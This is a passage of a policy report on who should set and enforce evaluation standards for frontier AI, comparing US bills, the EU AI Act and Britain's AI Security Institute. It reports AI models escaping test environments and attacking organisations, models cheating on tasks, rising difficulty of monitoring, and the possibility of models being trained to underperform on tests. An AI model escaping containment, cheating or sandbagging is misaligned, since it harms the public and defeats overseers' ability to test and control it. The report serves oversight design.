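*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a body to address the problem of lenient assessors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, which had both published false accounts that their auditor approved. Publicly traded American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors must register with the PCAOB, follow its auditing standards and let its inspectors review samples of their work. The PCAOB can fine an audit firm or ban it from auditing public companies. Fees on those companies and on brokers fund the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board and approves its rules and budget.

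An AI version would write standards for audits and re-examine some finished audits to see what the auditors had missed. This would give auditors who want repeat business from a developer a reason not to be too lenient. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this idea, since the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to validate an earlier one. But it does not require regular inspections of IVOs, and the firms that carry out the yearly compliance audits would not need a licence.

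Financial auditors know what to check because they compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. AI auditors lack that advantage. On a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, similarly said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards companies would have to meet. Without those definitions, an overseer inspecting auditors might learn only that they had all followed the same inadequate checklist.

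The counterargument is that waiting also has drawbacks. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Early audits could also help produce the missing standards, if the overseer collected the results and revised its text.

### Agencies that could block a release

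Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that would have the power to block model releases from the day it opens. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and contrasted it with Hassabis's. Both men want the United States to lead, cite cyber and biological dangers, and would cover only the small class of models that could do catastrophic harm. They differ on whether the government should make the final decision.

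The FAA writes safety rules for aircraft, and the maker of a new airliner has to show that its design meets them, using calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. If the agency is satisfied, it certifies the design. Airlines can't carry passengers on an uncertified aircraft, so a new design stays out of service while the FAA is reviewing it or has doubts about it. A similar agency for AI would have to approve a model before its developer could release it, whereas developers can now release a model unless somebody finds a legal way to stop them.

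The argument for granting this power at the start is that the developers who pose the greatest danger could opt out during a voluntary period. A careful developer would submit its model and wait for the results, but one that is reckless or about to lose a race might not.

But the FAA can rely on well-understood physics and the lessons of a century of crashes. A new AI agency would have to approve or reject models before anyone had shown that its tests predict harm. It would probably block some useful models and approve some dangerous ones, and might lose public trust either way. Hassabis's plan to try the tests first is a sensible response.

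Government certification still depends on industry. The FAA delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators criticised the agency's oversight. An AI agency would start with far fewer experts than the FAA and might have to delegate even more.

The American AI Security Act would make the NSA responsible for reviewing AI models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information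 about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without waiting if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right about at least some tests, because a tester can't check whether a model has worked out a classified weapon design without knowing the design.

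The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also means a model could reach the public because the reviewers ran out of time. That would be most likely when several developers released models in the same month, as competitors often do. Choosing the NSA raises a deeper problem, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and so has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Since much of the evidence would be secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a recommendation served public safety or the agency's other work.

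### Building on NIST

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October that gives the leading role to CAISI's parent agency, NIST. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, including standards that cover loss of control and AI agents that escape test environments. The government and third-party groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents.

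The framework is appealing largely because it would match each test to the people who know most about it. A committee aide told Roll Call that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while third-party testers might be better at detecting whether an agent deceives its operators. Continuous testing could also catch problems that appear only after release, when users find new uses for a model.

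The framework has no legislative text, though, and doesn't specify what would happen to a developer that failed. The aide said later discussions would determine enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties. Penalties would be a big change for NIST, which is mainly known for voluntary standards. Companies may be less frank with an agency whose findings could lead to a prosecution.

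Several bills would instead establish CAISI in law and keep its work voluntary. One of them, S. 3952, directs the centre to develop voluntary testing standards. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the bill, and Cantwell co-sponsored it. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted text that would have the Commerce Secretary establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also included a permanent CAISI, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

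A statute would make it harder for a new administration to close the centre and might help with recruiting and long-term planning, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a repeat of the administration's interventions in 2026. Under the discussion draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, much as the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act. To resist that kind of pressure, the centre would probably need a legal duty to publish and a director protected from removal, as Sentencing Commission members are.

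### The designs compared

The table leaves out the administration's draft order, which has not been published. It fills in the details for Amodei's agency and the auditors' overseer from the FAA and the PCAOB, respectively.

| Design | Writes the standard | Collects the data | Runs the tests | Decides on release | Pays | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body, with developers' help at first | The body | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Developer at first; later, a model must pass | Mostly industry | A federal overseer, as yet unnamed |
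| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary sets minimums; developers and IVOs add the detail | Under Secretary | Developers and IVOs | Developer, except in an emergency | Developers pay auditors and IVOs; Congress would have to fund most of the office | Federal courts |
| Overseer for auditors | The overseer, for audits only | The overseer, through inspections | Private auditors | Developer | Fees on developers | A parent agency |
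| Amodei's agency | The agency | The agency | Developer, under supervision | The agency | Mostly government | Federal courts |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with Defense and the NSA | NSA | NSA | NSA's recommendations generally bind, unless the review is late | Government | Federal courts |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government, through incident reports | Government and third parties | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
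| CAISI bills | CAISI, as voluntary guidance | CAISI | CAISI, by agreement | Developer | Government | Commerce Secretary |

Hassabis's body and Amodei's agency come closest to a full hybrid with binding power, since each would write the tests, see the results and eventually control access to the market. The FRONTIER Act is more dispersed, but the office that writes the rules would also receive the incident reports and assessments. That combination was the feature that served the Sentencing Commission best, and it could let the office learn where its rules were failing.

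### The position in December 2026

None of these designs is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, and by September it had moved no further. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

They would do so in a Congress newly controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An exit poll found that more than half of voters weighed AI and data centres heavily in choosing a candidate. Cantwell's framework was only a minority-party proposal in October, but she is now in line to chair the Commerce Committee.

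Trahan has begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. The original would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* had objected to this and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. The full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

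According to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

That could lose the bill more than one Republican vote. Protection from a patchwork of state laws was the main thing the bill offered technology companies, which have long wanted a single national standard. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has said any federal standard must deal with the patchwork. Supporters of the rewrite can reply that a weak federal law would be worse than none if it also stopped states from passing stronger ones.

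The Democrats can't pass the bill unless they change the Senate's rules or attract some Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so even a united party would be four short. Trump, who has resisted measures that might slow the industry, could also veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

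Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies bipartisan openings but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. The speakers on Schruers's panel disagreed about most things, but they were also doubtful. A Utah legislator wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and a privacy advocate didn't expect one. Schruers thought something would pass but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If he is right, a statute for CAISI is a plausible candidate, because members of both parties have sponsored one and it would require very little of developers.

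## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom divide the work?

Congress has not yet chosen among these designs, but two arrangements are already in place in Europe. The European Union has a binding law on frontier models and an office to enforce it. The United Kingdom has a public institute that tests models and publishes findings but can't order a developer to do anything.

### Who does what under the AI Act

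The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, among other things, and places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". These are roughly the frontier models, and they are identified mainly by training compute. Their developers must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law's original text (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024) requires the tests to reflect the state of the art but doesn't name any tests or set a pass mark. Several institutions share the work of filling in the detail and enforcing the law.

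| Institution | Role for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| European Parliament and Council (the member governments) | Passed the Act and can block changes to its thresholds |
| European Commission, the EU's executive | Can change the thresholds, judges whether the code of practice is adequate, and can fine developers or restrict their models |
| AI Office, part of the Commission | Organises the drafting of the code, collects incident reports and can evaluate models |
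| AI Board, with one member per country | Advises the Commission, including before any evaluation |
| Scientific panel of 60 independent experts | Alerts the AI Office to risks and helps to develop tests |
| Developers | Run most of the tests and document the results |

The powers are less scattered than they appear in the table. The AI Office is legally a function of the Commission, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that it has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. One institution therefore oversees the code, gathers the evidence, can run tests and decides cases. On paper, this makes it a fuller hybrid than the US Sentencing Commission, which leaves individual cases to judges.

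The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only when the information it has requested from the developer proves insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the results raise serious concern, it can require new safeguards, and it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million.

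Developers don't need the EU's permission to release a model. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The EU can, however, take a model off the market.

The Commission changes the thresholds by delegated act, a rule that Parliament and the Council have authorised it to make. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets either of them block such an act within three months, or extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these acts. This is a stronger check than Congress has on the Sentencing Commission, because either institution can act alone. The United States couldn't simply copy it, because the Supreme Court struck down one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

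### The code of practice

The EU's nearest equivalent to an evaluation standard for frontier models is a code of practice. The AI Office recruited 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups contributed. The experts circulated three drafts and published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners complained that this gave the companies too much influence.

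The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework that defines levels of risk and specifies which ones the developer will accept. It then evaluates each model, compares the results with the framework and reports to the AI Office. The code requires it to consider cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But the developer drafts its own release standard, much as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

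Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses still has to show the Commission that it meets its legal duties by some other adequate means, so the code has some force even though it is only a guideline.

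According to the July regulation's preamble, following a code gives a developer no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission considers the AI Board's opinion and then publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. If it isn't, the Commission can write common rules itself, unless a committee of national representatives blocks them.

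### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision between those dates was very cooperative. He dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

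OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

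The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked how they had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

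These proceedings would test the limits of the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The incidents arose in testing, but the Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. The companies could reply that this reading leaves very little of the exemption.

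Lack of testing capacity may prove a bigger obstacle than the wording. The scientific panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building secure environments to test advanced models itself. An open letter that Uuk summarised in November complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them.

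Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has also found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That number is a campaign group's estimate, but lawmakers seem to share the worry, since the July regulation entitles the AI Office to adequate resources. The regulation leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

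### Late standards from CEN and CENELEC

EU lawmakers set broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. They leave the technical detail to two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. The members of both are national standards bodies, and companies supply many of the experts on their committees. A joint committee drafts each standard, invites comments, and puts the text to the national bodies for a vote.

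If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which the code of practice does not provide. This means authorities must assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

The Commission had asked for the AI standards by April 2025. More than a year later they were still not ready, although many of the rules they were meant to explain would apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed the rules. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI in products that already need safety checks has until 2 August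 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, so CEN and CENELEC weren't solely responsible.

There was a fair case for waiting, since a company can't sensibly prove that its system is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But the postponement also shows the risk of making a law depend on a text that someone else has to write, because lawmakers could set a deadline for companies but couldn't make the committees agree in time to meet it.

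The code of practice arrived much faster than the harmonised standards, probably because a small group of experts could settle disputes instead of seeking agreement among dozens of national bodies. It also carried less legal weight, so its drafters had less to disagree about. The speed advantage may not last, because developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard replaces it, and the work could then move to the slower standards process.

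### The Meroni doctrine

The EU could have set up an independent agency for AI, but its case law limits how much judgement an agency may exercise. The limit comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that subsidised scrap metal, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy it had to pay. The European Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined tasks if it could check the work against objective criteria, but not broad discretion over policy, because that would shift power to people the treaty had not made responsible for it.

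The Court has since relaxed the doctrine a little. In 2014 it let the EU's financial markets agency keep an emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, because the law closely defined when the agency could use the power.

Under this doctrine, an AI agency could probably run tests or check whether a developer had filed its reports. It would have a weaker legal basis for deciding how much systemic risk is acceptable or whether to recall a model, because nobody has yet written precise criteria for either decision. Keeping the AI Office inside the Commission avoids this problem, since the treaties give the Commission discretion over policy.

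The drawback is that the Commission has other interests to protect, because it also runs EU trade policy. Bloomberg noted that formal investigations could increase tensions with the United States, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. An independent agency might find those tensions easier to ignore. Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the elected Parliament can dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds vote, and that whoever decides which risks the public must accept should be accountable to elected representatives.

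The doctrine also raises a question about CEN and CENELEC, because private committees write texts that have legal effects. The usual defence is that companies can comply in other ways, and that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, has no statute of its own. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Transformer reported in 2026 that the institute still had no direct regulatory powers.

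The AI Security Institute's review of its first year, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests cover many areas and take a week or two, including the write-up. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's best performance and attacking its safeguards. The biggest jumps in ability call for several weeks of work by outside specialists or other experts, sometimes including trials of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search. The institute acknowledged it didn't yet know how often the quick tests would miss something the slower ones would catch.

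The institute had also begun to identify capability thresholds and wanted to define in advance which test results would cross them. Together, these would make up most of an evaluation standard. But the institute considered the science too young for its tests to certify that a model was safe, which is a reasonable argument against giving the tests legal force too early.

CAISI does similar work, but the British institute has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Since CAISI has about $15 million this year, the British figure should be a little under $90 million. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from CAISI.

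This is an imperfect measure of who does better work, because developers choose what to include in their own documents, and CAISI may have found problems that never appeared there. The White House's pause on CAISI's reports also made it harder to judge the centre by its publications. Still, developers had the British findings while preparing to release some of the world's most capable models, and evidently thought them worth reporting.

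The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI, by contrast, seems to have had little say when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. Neither body had legal power, so the difference in influence probably comes more from money and from whether ministers or White House officials wanted to listen.

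The institute has mostly produced better information and, presumably, led developers to repair some safeguards. It can't make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. The published vulnerabilities don't show how many the developers fixed, or how many they would have found without help.

### Joining and dividing the functions

The EU has strong powers but little testing capacity of its own, while the UK has strong testers but no release standard for them to apply. Many other countries are closer to the EU's position. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

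The AI Office receives incident reports and also oversees the code, and combining data collection with rule-writing should help it. In Britain, the institute can improve its own tests, but when they reveal a new danger, it has no binding rule to correct.

Enforcement is harder to combine with testing. A developer can show the British institute a weakness without handing over evidence for a fine, but showing the Commission the same weakness might start a case. Mätzler's account of cooperation being replaced by formal requests fits this concern, though it doesn't show that developers now share less. The threat of a fine is also useful, because the Commission could require answers about the summer's break-ins that the British institute could only request.

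Dividing the work also creates a risk that one part will be held up by another, as the high-risk rules were by CEN and CENELEC. A fallback reduces that risk only if somebody is ready to use it. The Commission, for example, could write its own specifications for high-risk systems, but those were late as well.

Britain has avoided some of these delays by relying on informal links. For example, the institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister. This gets findings to the prime minister quickly, but it works only if the prime minister wants to hear them.

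## Which models should be covered, and what counts as passing?

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models a standard covers by using numbers that are easy to check, such as the amount of computing a developer used. Deciding which test results count as a pass is harder because it depends on evidence about what a model can do, and that evidence became harder to collect during 2026.

### Choosing a trigger

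Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold ten times higher and adds duties based on the developer's size. Hassabis would use benchmark scores instead.

| Trigger | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Duties for models with systemic risk |
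| Training compute, FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and on incidents |
| Developer size, FRONTIER Act ("large") | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published framework and yearly audit |
| Developer size, FRONTIER Act ("very large") | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Assessment by an IVO |
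| Benchmark scores, Hassabis | Set and regularly updated by the Standards Body | Review before release |

The main argument for training compute is that a developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can also make rough checks because, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out, the largest data centres are too big and use too much power to hide.

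Training compute is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The threshold becomes less reliable each year as better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations.

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to do this, drawn from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025): fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an old model instead of training a new one, and using more compute when the model answers questions. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24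 in one that tries many answers or reasons for longer. The second model would fall below both laws' compute thresholds.

The laws close some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act counts the original computing plus any used for fine-tuning or other substantial changes. Pistillo and Villalobos thought EU law would probably count the computing used to enlarge a model.

The EU is more lenient towards a company that modifies someone else's model. The company generally becomes responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the company can't know the original figure and the model already poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published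 ahead of 2 August deadline*. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), so a company could train an open-weight model to be better at hacking without coming near a third.

Neither law's threshold counts the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it, which makes sense in principle, but a developer can't know in advance how much computing its customers will use on a hard question. It seems more practical to account for this computing in the tests, by giving the model as much as a serious attacker could afford.

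A different kind of evasion is to spread a training run over many small sites, which makes a false report harder to catch but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Registering clusters above a certain speed or memory size would help, as would chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

Revenue and spending are easier to audit than compute, and a size threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. But size reflects a developer's resources more than the danger of its model. A laboratory that raised $12 billion, spent it all on AI and sold almost nothing would not need a framework or an audit under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal use could stay in that position for years. The bill counts affiliates' money, so a company cannot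 avoid the limits by splitting in two, but free computing from an unaffiliated partner might not count as spending.

Developers that spend less are also catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that GLM-5.2, then the open-weight model best at cyberattacks, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. If regulators base the trigger on the richest companies' spending, they could miss a competitor that spends less but has a model with the same dangerous skills a few months later.

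The FRONTIER Act makes this harder to correct because the Under Secretary may raise its thresholds but not lower them. The bill lists algorithmic efficiency as one reason for changing them, although more efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

Benchmark scores come closest to measuring what the standard is about, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. A small model built for biology might score badly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous. A developer could also avoid coverage by training its model to do badly on the chosen tests, or by submitting it without its best tools. Hassabis argues that being designated a Frontier Lab would carry prestige, which might well tempt a start-up looking for investors. The designation would be less tempting once it required a company to pass a test before each release.

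The EU's combination of triggers is better than any one of them alone. The Commission can designate a model below the compute line if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and according to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets a developer argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. Compute works as a first screen, as Ansari recommends. The weakness is that somebody has to notice a dangerous model below the line, and the AI Office has little testing capacity of its own.

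### From a test result to a judgement about risk

A test result means little without a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and what help they would need. The FRONTIER Act starts from the harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Drafters of a standard would have to work back from that harm to a task that a model can attempt in a laboratory.

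In its review of its first year, the AI Security Institute described how to test models for dangerous capabilities. If the feared attacker is a beginner, testers should use questions a beginner would ask, perhaps taken from recordings of real beginners. They need several tests for each danger, because the institute found that a model could be weak in one area of hacking and strong in another. Some tasks are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a safer substitute and must show that success at it predicts success at the real task.

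They also have to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. This can involve better prompts, extra training, software tools, or getting past the safeguards, and it can change the result a great deal. AISI's cyber tests in the spring capped models at 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per task. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, without the cap models would have succeeded so often that AISI could no longer have calculated how long a task they could handle. If a pass mark doesn't fix the token budget, whoever runs the test decides its most important term.

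The threat model also determines which measure of success to use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short hacking tasks at least once, while its average success rate in longer scenarios was 59%. An average suits an attacker who gets one chance, but whether the model ever succeeds matters more when the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

Safeguards reduce the risk, but their strength is hard to express as a percentage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still gets through, and a patient attacker can rephrase. The time experts need to break the safeguards may be a more useful measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports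 that this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. A standard could require that a skilled team fail to find a general way past the safeguards in, for example, 200 hours. Such a requirement would mean little for an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards.

The standard must also specify who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. It took extra steps before releasing Astra because the model's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI couldn't rule out that level. This approach counts uncertainty against release, whereas a rule requiring proof of danger would have allowed OpenAI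 to proceed without those steps.

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how much risk to tolerate. In tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. But Gray Swan said in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that developers should aim for almost zero, because agents get many chances to cheat every day. At 0.8%, a thousand chances would produce about eight cases of cheating.

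Each developer now mostly makes this judgement for itself. AISI's leaders complained about this in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November, Inc. Russia reported, and added that outsiders often can't check whether companies keep to their own limits. They promised draft voluntary standards within weeks. Whether experts should decide how much risk is tolerable is a question of legitimacy, but nobody can design a test until the standard specifies a number.

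### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose the standard requires 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in under 5% of attempts. A model whose true success rate is 5% or more should then pass the test no more than one time in twenty.

The simplest test allows no successes. A model with a true success rate of 5% fails all of n independent attempts with probability 0.95^n, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. A developer would therefore need 59 attempts without a success to pass. The standard could instead allow up to three successes in 153 attempts, which gives the same protection against a dangerous model.

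The longer test passes safer models much more often. A model with a true rate of 2% comfortably meets the standard, but it would complete 59 attempts without a success only about 30% of the time. It would pass the longer test about 63% of the time. The table adds a third test and shows how long each test would take if attempts lasted five hours and were run one at a time.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Pass rate if true rate is 5% | Pass rate if true rate is 2% | Pass rate if true rate is 1% | Testing time |
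|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 55% | 12 days |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 63% | 93% | 32 days |
| 311 | 9 | 5.0% | 90% | Over 99% | 65 days |

All three tests are equally strict with a model at the limit. The extra attempts mainly protect developers whose models are safe enough, so there is a fair argument for letting developers pay for them. A body with a small budget would be tempted to use the 59-attempt test, but it would then wrongly refuse 70% of models with a true rate of 2%. Testers could save time by running copies of the test in parallel, but each copy needs its own simulated network and computing power.

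Current practice is far from these numbers. In AISI's spring tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). This showed that the model could complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even ten failures in ten attempts would rule out only rates above about 26%.

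Wrongful refusals become more likely when a standard covers several dangers. Suppose a model has a true rate of 2% on each of ten tasks. If the results are independent, it would pass all ten tests only about 1% of the time with 153 attempts per test, and about 36% of the time with 311. The drafters could require even more attempts, or set one limit for a group of related tasks.

Retests create the opposite problem by making it easier to pass by chance. A model with a true rate of 5% has only a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-attempt test, but if its developer can run the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 39%. The standard has to fix the number of attempts in advance and require the developer to report all of them.

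The 5% limit may also be too generous. An attacker who made 59 independent attempts with a model at the limit would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. With a model at 2%, the chance of at least one success would still be about 70%. The limit makes sense only if something else, such as an alert defender or a suspended account, stops the attacker after a few tries.

### When the arithmetic stops working

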